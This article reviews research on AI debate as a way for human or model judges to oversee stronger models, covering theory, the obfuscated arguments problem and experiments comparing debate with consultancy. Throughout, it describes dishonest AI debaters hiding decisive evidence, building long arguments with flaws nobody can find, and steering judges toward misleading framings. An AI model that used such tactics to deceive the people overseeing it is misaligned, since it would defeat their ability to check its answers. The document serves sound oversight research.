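Irving and colleagues give the example of a picture that two debaters can see and the judge can't. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle she has marked contains the cat's green eye. Bob claims it shows a dog and says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would reach the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to explain that away too, and the argument continues until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge. The researchers played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but left a formal test for later.

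They also make a mathematical argument, in which a simple program replaces the human judge and both debaters play perfectly. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. The problems it can solve alone form a class called P. If an advocate gives it a proposed solution to check, it can handle a wider class called NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check, as in sudoku.

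Two debaters extend its reach much further. Suppose Alice wants the judge to answer yes to a question *q*, Bob wants it to answer no, and they take turns making statements *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. If *H* is the judge's verdict, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, then Alice can force a win exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement and then respond to each of Bob's replies so that, whatever he says, the judge ends up saying yes. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. One such problem is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both players play perfectly.

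Irving and colleagues show how this works for counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says that 97 are below 512 and 76 are above it. The 97 is correct, so Bob challenges the 76, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. After ten splits, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures and test that number. Each further split doubles the range they can cover, so a hundred splits are enough for more than 10³⁰ numbers.

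### How the experiments depart from the theory

In the prime-counting debate, a debater who makes one false claim loses, even if everything else it said was true. The debaters therefore only need to argue about one disputed point at a time, and the judge can ignore almost all the evidence.

The judge in the experiments by Khan and colleagues has no such rule. It reads up to 900 words of argument and may forgive a false statement if the rest is convincing. Khan and colleagues also assign the debaters their answers, whereas Irving and colleagues let them choose, even if both choose the same one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the original protocol is stricter, but argue that judging whole transcripts is already useful.

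The PSPACE result therefore doesn't guarantee that their format works, and their experiments don't confirm the result even if the format scores well. They test a more modest idea, that the side with the right answer has an advantage when the judge hears everything. If the evidence is too long for the judge to read, their format also loses the main benefit Irving and colleagues hoped for, settling a huge argument by examining a small part of it.

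### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob can win the prime-counting debate only if he knows which half of Alice's count is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The theory assumes he can, since it gives both debaters unlimited computing power.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe debates they ran between people, many about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often break a false claim into many plausible steps without anyone being able to tell which step was wrong. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge hears much the same exchange in both cases.

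Their simplest example asks whether RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, has any prime factors. The honest debater shows that it does with a test that detects factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors smaller than X and none larger. At least one of these claims is false, but to reliably tell which, the honest debater would have to be able to factor RSA-2048, and factoring such numbers is hard enough that encryption relies on it.

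Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge in practice. The honest debater could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them, so a mistake in the honest proof would probably have been found. In the physics debates, they couldn't find a similar way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

A debater can construct such an argument without knowing where the flaw will be. It picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, but has only about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim implies its answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

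Random checks don't help much if a single mistake can ruin the argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge would have to check 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding the mistake. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 100 steps were wrong, 30 random checks would expose a false conclusion about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

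Researchers have since proposed two ways around the problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. They prove that the honest debater can then win with polynomial computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults a person about only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. If a model drafted a legal contract, for example, a person would have to read only a few sentences of it.

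The opponent matters in this proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the best-known results about checking a single advocate fail when the answer depends on human judgement as well as formal rules, and that competition between two advocates can make up for this. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended some single-advocate methods to such problems, so an opponent may not always be necessary.

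Writing everything out may not be feasible, though. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that reasoning an AI can judge in a short form may become impossibly long when expanded so that a person can judge it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the debate short by changing the opponent's role. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can give many of the claims low probabilities. The prover can't reliably show that any one of these probabilities is unreasonable, so the estimator wins without having to find the flaw.

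This also makes it harder to defend a true claim. Suppose a correct argument needs 100 independent steps to hold, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance. The chance that all of them hold is then 37%, although each estimate is off by one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't have a large effect on the conclusion. The prover loses if it can't find a stable argument, even when its claim is true. They consider this the safer mistake, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The current version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

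Both solutions are proofs about idealized debaters. Khan and colleagues' debates don't test how judges would handle an obfuscated argument, because three short arguments about a story leave little room to build one.

### How much more accurate is debate than consultancy?

In the main comparison by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo played all the advocates:

| Judge | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate | Difference |
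|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 54% | 76% | 22 points |
| Human | 78% | 88% | 10 points |

Adding an opponent cut the share of wrong verdicts almost in half, from 46% to 24% for model judges and from 22% to 12% for human judges. Human judges with a single consultant still did slightly better than model judges that read a debate.

The 22-point difference for model judges is unlikely to be luck, even with only 47 questions. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 400 questions, and debate did better with every model they used as a judge.

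The human results come from 21 judges who gave 953 verdicts on the same 47 questions, across static and interactive versions of both formats. The software generated a new transcript for each verdict, so the scores don't depend on a few unusually good or bad debates. In the static versions, the advantage of debate had a p-value of 0.001, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about once in a thousand experiments if the formats were equally good. The evidence is weaker in the interactive versions, which are the closer match, with a p-value of 0.048, or about one in twenty.

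Debate also came out ahead in all six smaller batches that the same judges had worked through before the main test. Those batches compared the two formats with different questions and changing prompts and word limits.

In an earlier study, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer questions from the same dataset. Michael and colleagues later found that debate did help when people were the debaters. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons: their debates were longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges couldn't read any of the story, whereas Parrish's judges could read it briefly. The judge's questions can't be essential, because Khan and colleagues found the same human accuracy in static debate, where judges can't ask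 any.

The quality of the debaters probably matters too. Khan and colleagues note that Michael and colleagues found no benefit when models did the debating. The debaters in Khan and colleagues' study had sixteen attempts at each argument.

### Why judges still got some debates wrong

In the main test, human judges gave the wrong answer in roughly 60 debates, which Khan and colleagues examined in the same way as the failed consultancies. The table leaves out causes that contributed to 5% of the mistakes or fewer:

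| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts in debate |
|---|---|
| The correct debater used evidence poorly | 67% |
| The correct debater didn't respond adequately to its opponent | 26% |
| The correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The correct answer was only implicit in the story | 14% |
| The debate was hard to follow | 9% |

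Some mistakes again had several causes, and the figures combine static and interactive debates.

The correct debater often failed to quote a passage from the story that clearly supported the right answer or disproved something the opponent had said. Debaters also wasted space by repeating quotes from earlier rounds. In consultancy, judges usually went wrong because a dishonest consultant kept the key passage from them. Training debaters to win should lead them to overlook fewer helpful passages, since finding those passages would help them win, but a dishonest consultant already benefits from hiding the key passage.

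Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters, not the judges, are the main obstacle to higher accuracy. This is plausible, but they examined only the debates that judges got wrong. Debaters arguing for the correct answer may also have chosen poor quotes in many of the debates that judges got right, in which case poor quotes would explain less than the 67% suggests. Better debaters also wouldn't fix every mistake, because some correct answers depend on the story as a whole and no short passage proves them.

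The judge causes some of the errors. Majority voting, which did not help in consultancy, raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in debate by about four points. Voting can correct a careless reading only if the transcript contains enough evidence to get the answer right, and debate transcripts seem to contain it more often than consultancy transcripts do.

### Does the opponent help by arguing or by adding evidence?

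An opponent adds a second set of quotes as well as a second set of arguments. Khan and colleagues tested quotes alone, arguments alone, and both together, which helps separate their effects.

In debate, as in consultancy, the model judge did best with quotes alone and worst with arguments alone. Letting the debaters explain their quotes helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the explanations in their other experiments because they make debates easier for people to read and are closer to how people use language models.

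This result fits poorly with the idea that lies are easy to refute. If debate helped mainly through refutation, a judge should do better when the debaters can argue about what the quotes mean. For a model judge, an opponent may help mainly because it has a reason to quote the evidence for the other side.

Extending debates to as many as six rounds did not raise accuracy, although extending consultancies had. Model judges were generally most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. In the first round, neither debater has seen the other's argument, so neither can rebut it. Later rounds give the debaters more opportunity to answer each other, but they did not make GPT-4-Turbo more accurate and made GPT-3.5-Turbo considerably less accurate.

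Khan and colleagues suspect that the debater on the wrong side becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on. However, GPT-4-Turbo rated the wrong side's drafts lower in later rounds and the right side's drafts higher, which suggests the opposite. But it rated each draft against a stand-in, not the opponent's real argument. A wrong argument might look weak on its own and still distract the judge from a good one. The right side may also run out of useful quotes.

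Human judges may benefit more than model judges from debaters' replies to each other. In the sample debate about Eddie and Teena, the deciding point came in a reply to the opponent's opening argument. Failure to answer the opponent also contributed to about a quarter of human judges' wrong verdicts. Sixteen of the 21 judges filled in a survey partway through the study, and none said they usually decided after the first round. Most said they relied mainly on the quotes, but seven thought more than three rounds would be useful. Khan and colleagues tried the longer debates only with model judges.

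## What changes when the judge can question the debaters?

A judge who reads a finished debate may still have a doubt that neither debater addressed. In interactive debate, the judge can raise it while the debaters can still respond. After every round except the last, the judge may ask for clarification, name a smaller question that seems decisive, or press one debater on a specific claim. The judge's remark is added to the transcript, so both debaters learn of the concern even when the question is for only one of them.

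In the version that Khan and colleagues tested, the debaters write their first arguments, the judge types a comment, and the software generates the next round. The judge can comment twice in a three-round debate. Judges often refer to the debaters by name or letter, so the prompts have to include those labels. This means the researchers have to rerun the whole debate to test the opposite order, whereas with static debates they can swap the labels on a finished transcript.

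Questions are meant to steer the debate towards whatever the judge is unsure of. Both debaters have read the story, but without questions they can't tell what the judge has understood, and may spend their 150 words proving something the judge already accepts.

Michael and colleagues saw signs of this problem in pilot debates where the judge stayed silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters weren't sure whether they had dealt with a point, and could get drawn into arguing it again. Judges sometimes had basic confusions that nobody cleared up. The honest debater often stopped too soon, overestimating how convincing their case would be to someone who hadn't read the story. These were impressions, not measurements of accuracy, and some of the problems may have come from letting the debaters decide when to stop. The researchers responded by giving the judge a turn in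 every round.

### A debate in which the judge's remarks helped

One debate that Michael and colleagues print is about Pashkov, the Soviet spy who sells arms to some Cubans to make them his scapegoats. Debater A, who argues for the right answer, opens with the lines that the judge in the consultancy never found, but the judge in this debate still leans toward the wrong answer at first.

After the opening statements, the judge gives the wrong answer a 70% chance, complaining that A hasn't mentioned any arms, although A's first quote mentions a cache of small arms. The judge also asks A why an ambulance matters to the plot, and whether the "fat little Russian" whom the Cubans accuse is Pashkov. A points out the judge's misreading, explains that Pashkov needs the ambulance to trade places with an American colonel, and quotes Pashkov describing himself as short and fat.

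The judge apologizes, moves to 60% for the right answer, and asks how Pashkov framed the Cubans. Debater A replies with a new quote, in which Pashkov leaves a stolen car with an invoice inside that he has taken from the Cubans. The judge ends the debate with 99% on the right answer.

The question about the framing brought out new evidence, though A might have quoted the invoice anyway. The complaint about the arms was at least as useful, because it showed A that the judge had misread the opening statement. Judges usually don't know when they have misread something, so they can't ask about it, but they may reveal the mistake by explaining which way they lean and why. Michael and colleagues chose this example because debate worked and consultancy failed, so it shows how a judge's remarks can help but not how often they do.

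### Separating the opponent from the questions

Static debate adds an opponent to ordinary consultancy but removes the judge's questions. If those questions help the judge, the opponent must help more than the difference in scores suggests, but if they distract the judge, removing them may account for part of debate's lead. Kenton and colleagues describe the same two formats, one in which a judge questions a consultant and one in which two debaters compete to convince a judge.

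Khan and colleagues separated the two changes by testing human judges in four conditions:

| | The human judge only reads and decides | The human judge also takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo questions the consultant | The human questions the consultant |
| Debate | Nobody questions the debaters | The human questions the debaters |
| Test of debate's advantage over consultancy | p = 0.001 | p = 0.048 |

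Each judge answered the same 47 questions, but the researchers assigned the questions to different formats for different judges, so an easy batch couldn't favour one format.

In the static versions, GPT-4-Turbo questions the consultant but no one questions the debaters, so consultancy and debate differ in both the number of advocates and the presence of questions. In the interactive versions, a human asks questions in both formats, so debate's lead there is better evidence that having an opponent helps.

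That evidence is also weaker statistically. Static and interactive debate gave the same accuracy, and each condition had a similar number of verdicts, so the larger p-value probably means consultancy did somewhat better when the human asked the questions. However, Khan and colleagues saw no significant difference between the static and interactive versions. Every consultancy they ran included questions, so the experiment can't show how much questions help a consultancy judge.

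Comparing static and interactive debate isolates the effect of the judge's questions, and human judges were equally accurate in both. However, questions could have helped or harmed judges by a few percentage points without the experiment detecting it. The 953 verdicts average about 240 per condition. At 88% accuracy, samples of that size leave a margin of error of roughly six points on the difference, even if every verdict was independent.

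Khan and colleagues also tested interactive debate with model judges on 400 questions, using GPT-4-Turbo as the questioner. Adding questions lowered the accuracy of every model judge. All the judges read the same transcripts, so Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo saw GPT-4-Turbo's questions rather than their own. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether those judges would have benefited from asking about their own doubts. But GPT-4-Turbo read its own questions, and its accuracy fell too. In the main comparison, model judges still did better with interactive debate than with consultancy, so adding questions did not eliminate the benefit of having an opponent.

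### Human and AI debaters in the 2023 experiment

In the earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge could ask questions in both formats from the start. Nineteen people served as both advocates and judges: 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six of the researchers, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. GPT-4 replaced the human advocates in some sessions, but the judge was always human.

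The judge begins by giving a probability for each answer. Both debaters then write their opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, Debater A and Debater B speak in turn, so B can answer A within the same round, unlike in the simultaneous debates Khan and colleagues ran. The software shows the judge both debaters' statements together because dishonest debaters often took longer to write, and the delay might have given them away.

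Each debater can write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes, and a consultant's limits are twice as high. The judge can also write 750 characters per turn and has to update the probabilities each time. The advocates can see these probabilities, so they know which way the judge is leaning as well as what the judge has asked.

The researchers collected 413 sessions:

| Advocates | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average number of rounds |
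|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human advocates, judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04), although the debates were about a third shorter. Debaters also revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% for consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can partly trust a debater's claim if the opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support every claim with quotes.

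With GPT-4, the two formats did not differ significantly. GPT-4 debaters quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters, and 35% of the text they quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for humans. Judges also rated them lower for responding to each other's arguments (1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for humans). An opponent who repeats quotes and doesn't respond to the other side gives the judge little that a consultant wouldn't.

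The judge could ask questions in all four conditions, so the experiment measures what an opponent adds, not what questions add. With human advocates, debate beat consultancy, as it did in the interactive comparison by Khan and colleagues, where the p-value was just under 0.05. Finding the advantage in two separate studies with different advocates makes it more believable than either study would alone.

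### How firm is the ten-point difference?

With samples this small, the ten-point lead for human debate is compatible with a true advantage of anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers began running debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June or add GPT-4 until July, and the group of participants changed over those months. When the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, the p-value rose slightly, to 0.0487.

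The late start could have helped or hurt judges' performance in consultancy. Judges saw the correct answer after every session, so by June many had learned a lot about how advocates mislead people. But most of their practice had been in debates, where they could rely on an opponent to expose a lie.

Michael and colleagues point out other limits. Their judges had no strong opinions before a debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate can change the mind of someone already convinced of the wrong answer. Short stories may differ from subjects that involve far more evidence or specialist reasoning. The human debaters may not have found the most effective ways to lie. Researchers can't easily check this by rereading the transcripts, because they would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

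### When is another round worth having?

Without a limit, a judge could keep asking until the debaters had quoted the entire story, and would then no longer need their help. Michael and colleagues discourage this by scoring the judge with the formula

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability the judge gives the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Leaving aside the cost of rounds, a judge who is certain and right scores 0, one who gives each answer 50% scores −1, and one who gives the correct answer only a 1% chance scores about −6.6. Judges get the best average score by reporting what they actually believe.

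Suppose a well-calibrated judge is 80% sure of an answer. Before subtracting the cost of any rounds, the expected score is:

0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) ≈ −0.72

At 90%, it is:

0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ −0.47

Moving from 80% to 90% confidence therefore raises the judge's expected score by about 0.25, five times the penalty for a round. This holds even if the judge might switch answers. For example, the next round might have a seven in eight chance of making the judge 90% sure of the current favourite, and a one in eight chance of making the judge 90% sure of the other answer. The expected score after the round is the same as if the judge were certain to end up 90% sure of the current favourite, so the judge should continue.

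Smaller changes may not be worth the cost:

| Confidence now | Confidence after one more round | Gain in expected score | Gain after paying 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 92% | 0.07 | 0.02 |

A judge who is 90% sure should accept the penalty for another round even to gain two points of confidence, because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily, but a judge at 50% who expects to reach only 60% should stop. Participants similarly suggested that judges who weren't learning much from GPT-4 should consider ending the session with low confidence.

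Judges scored −0.89 on average in human debate and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. Giving each answer 50% at the start and stopping would have scored −1, so judges in those three conditions would have done better on average that way, even though they picked the right answer at least 74% of the time. They lost points for using about four rounds and for being confident in some wrong answers. A judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer loses more than four points.

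### Judges often stopped too early

Judges gave the wrong answer in about 24 of the human debates. In a quarter of these, the judge decided after a single round, before either debater could reply to the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning.

By the formula, many of these judges should probably have continued. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped to avoid the time and effort of another round, as well as the 0.05 penalty. Judges were paid by the hour, so the score affected only their place on a leaderboard. One remedy would be to require an extra round after the opening statements and after any change of mind. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, partly to keep judges from stopping too early.

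Other mistakes had less to do with the stopping rule. In 46% of wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater failed to present important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. The dishonest debater exploited a mistaken intuition in 29%, and the honest debater didn't respond to the opponent in 21%. These categories overlap, and 46% is only about 11 debates. Still, judges who could ask anything sometimes overlooked an answer already in the transcript. The two most accurate judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, so some of these errors were probably avoidable.

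### Why might questions make no difference?

Khan and colleagues were surprised that questions did not improve human accuracy in debate. The judge's two chances to speak may have been too few. A judge could ask a question after the first round and follow it up after the second, but couldn't pursue anything that came up in the third. But the human debates in the earlier experiment averaged fewer than three rounds, and the judge in the Pashkov debate needed only two sets of remarks after the opening statements. More rounds might help with a complicated dispute, though most questions about these stories don't seem to need them.

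The questions may also have been too vague. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) includes a sample debate about why an article mentions so many prices. The judge asks one debater for more direct evidence and both for counterarguments with quotes, while leaving the probabilities at 50%. Khan and colleagues had already told their debaters to quote the story and attack each other's arguments, so a request like this would have added little to their debates. A request for one specific passage would put more pressure on a debater who can't produce it.

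Better prompts might help model judges ask more specific questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the prompt requires the judge to compare the evidence and identify claims that need more support before asking each debater a question. Before giving a verdict, the judge also has to compare how well the debaters answered.

Debaters don't always answer, though. While developing their prompts, Khan and colleagues noticed that some debaters failed to engage with the judge. Judges in the 2023 study also had trouble getting GPT-4 to provide new quotes when they asked for them. But in the main test by Khan and colleagues, the correct debater's failure to address the judge's questions contributed to only 5% of wrong debate verdicts, or about three cases. If good answers had reversed all three, accuracy in interactive debate would have risen by only about one percentage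 point.

A more likely explanation is that the opponent has read the story, wants to win, and has usually found the weak point already. Debater A did this in the debate about Eddie and Teena. A question helps only when the opponent has missed something that the judge can spot without reading the story.

However, debaters don't always make their disagreement easy to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advocates, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may benefit when the models narrow down their dispute. But the models in this format also cooperate rather than compete, and that alone may explain the gain.

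Questions can also have drawbacks. A debater who uses part of a 150-word limit to answer the judge has less room to answer the opponent. The dishonest debater can also learn from a question which doubts to address and which weaknesses the judge hasn't noticed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a model's answers can influence what the person asks next, so a dishonest debater might draw the judge into a side issue. In debate, the opponent can object, but that uses up more words. These drawbacks could offset some of the benefits and leave average accuracy unchanged.

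### Why did model judges do worse?

The drawbacks of questioning may be greater for models because they seem to use the judge's comments as hints. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates that people had taken part in, its confidence matched its accuracy better in the interactive debates than in the static ones. Khan and colleagues think this is probably because it could read the human judge's comments. They had seen a similar risk when training a model on transcripts from the 2023 study, so they removed the judge's last comment from each one because judges often said which answer they were leaning towards.

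A hint from a person who is usually right may help a model judge, but a hint from GPT-4-Turbo, which was less accurate than people, could reinforce a mistake. Khan and colleagues did not test this explanation for the drop in accuracy. One test would be to remove the questions from the transcripts, keep the debaters' answers, and see whether the judges' accuracy recovered.

Newer models may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, in one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, also found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. These results concern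 debate as a whole, but a judge that can't follow the arguments is also unlikely to ask useful questions about them.

### Where questions could still matter

The result for human judges comes from short debates about fiction, between advocates who knew exactly what the question meant. It doesn't show that questions are useless in consultancy, where the judge has no opposing debater to rely on. It also doesn't cover disputes too long for a judge to read in full, where someone has to decide which part to examine.

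Outside an experiment, the debaters may also need information that only the judge has. Michael and colleagues note that the right answer to a user's question can depend on the user's situation, values and reasons for asking. If someone asks which of two medical treatments is better, two debaters could argue about survival rates when the person cares most about side effects. The judge would then need to explain what they mean by "better" before either debater could give a useful answer. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater might manipulate the judge into accepting a version of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

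## What does each format ask of a human or model judge?

In every format the judge chooses between two answers, but the work that leads to the choice differs:

| Format | The judge's work | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Naive judging | Guess from general knowledge and the wording of the answers | Treating a hunch as evidence |
| Consultancy | Question one source that may be hiding something | Accepting a wrong answer because no contrary evidence turned up |
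| Debate | Compare two cases and decide which one the quotes support | Misreading the debate or overlooking the decisive quote |
| Interactive debate | Compare two cases and steer the debaters towards the doubtful point | Asking a vague question, or deciding before the debaters can reply |

A consultancy judge has to look for evidence that may not exist, while a debate judge mostly has to read carefully. Of the 16 judges who answered the survey by Khan and colleagues, 12 found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and three found them equally hard. Judges' accuracy also varied less from person to person in debate, so an organization that used debate would depend less on finding unusually good interrogators.

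### Choosing judges without an answer key

Developers can't choose judges by accuracy when they need oversight because nobody knows the right answers. Khan and colleagues worked under the same restriction. They recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each person judged 24 easy questions about articles from the magazine *Slate* and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about the science fiction stories and got no feedback.

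The researchers then measured how often each person agreed with the consensus and rated the quality of each person's explanations. They dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement and everyone whose explanations they had rated low, which left 21 judges. They checked accuracy only after making these cuts, and found that it ranked the judges in much the same order as agreement did.

Agreement among judges is a good guide to who is reliable only when most of them are right. If 60% of them believe a persuasive lie, the 40% who saw through it look unreliable. The accuracy check suggests that this rarely happened with these stories, but a developer without an answer key couldn't run that check. Because of the selection, the 88% accuracy in debate also describes only the better two-thirds of a group that Pareto had already vetted for reasoning ability, so a random member of the public might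 do worse.

### Do judges know when they are right?

Khan and colleagues wanted judges whose confidence matched their accuracy. They first tried a score that rewards honest probabilities, but many judges thought they could maximize it by always claiming complete confidence. The researchers removed the score and had the judges spend an hour or two on a calibration exercise from the forecasting site Metaculus.

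In the main test, people who judged debates were underconfident. If the researchers discarded every static-debate verdict with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Since 88% of all the verdicts were right, the accuracy of the discarded ones must have been about:

(0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) ÷ 0.35 ≈ 77%

The judges were only 55% to 70% confident in those answers. A developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to more judges. This would work less well with consultancy, where the confident verdicts were less accurate at every cut-off.

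People judging debates can be overconfident as well as underconfident. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people who judged statements about COVID-19 were overconfident in both debate and consultancy, especially when they claimed more than 80% confidence. Their Brier score, a measure of calibration, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The consultancy judges would have scored better, at 0.25, by answering 50% every time.

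### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike readers of an obscure story, the judges in the COVID-19 study had views on the subject before anyone argued about it. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on the pandemic and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the advocates and had reference documents to cite. The judge could ask questions in both formats, and each format had 448 sessions.

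| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The researchers stress that final scores were 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges, but only 4.7 points higher among sceptics, a difference that was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The results differ almost entirely because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

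The consultancy results suggest why when regrouped by whether the consultant was defending the truth. Mainstream judges were right 86% of the time with an honest consultant and 29% with a dishonest one. For sceptics, the figures were 82% and 47%. Mainstream judges were much more likely to believe a consultant who was wrong. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident chatbot, though the experiment didn't test that.

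The two groups began with nearly the same accuracy, so a person's general view of the pandemic did little to predict whether they would get a specific claim right. Someone who believes in masks can still misjudge a claim about how homemade cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The researchers got a range of outlooks by choosing judges for their beliefs, but neither group was usually wrong at the start. They tested claims about climate change only with model judges, so all the human results are about COVID-19.

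### When a general belief points to the wrong answer

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* ties the specific claims more closely to the general belief. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. For example, a person who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement in that pair is that the United States banned such flights.

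The experiments had 507 human participants across five conditions, and each person took part in only one session. In the two most relevant conditions, 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advocates. The task involved no hidden text or verified quotes, so the judges had to rely on their own limited knowledge of the subject.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
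| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before and after | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

The improvement in debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy changed more minds than debate, but about as often for the worse as for the better, and it left people more confident. In debate, though, more confident verdicts were more often right. When the researchers combined these judges with others who had read debates, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence.

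Part of the 16-point gain reflects the low starting score. A group that is right 41% of the time would rise to 50% if everyone tossed a coin instead. Coin tossing doesn't explain the whole result, though, because it would have made about 19 of the 38 correct answers wrong, and only four people switched from right to wrong.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is less reliable. The final scores differ by nine points, with a standard error of nearly eight, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The groups also started at different levels, since among people with a false general belief, 20% chose the right specific statement before a debate, compared with 37.5% before a consultancy.

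### How the mix of judges changes the result

The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, so where recruitment left the groups uneven, they removed people at random from the larger one. In the debate condition, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among the 47 people with true general beliefs and from 20.0% to 44.4% among the 45 with false ones, although neither gain was significant on its own.

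A different mix of the same people would have produced a different headline. The next table applies these group scores to three imaginary samples:

| Share of judges whose general belief is true | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 50% | 21 points |
| 50% | 41% | 57% | 16 points |
| 80% | 53% | 65% | 12 points |

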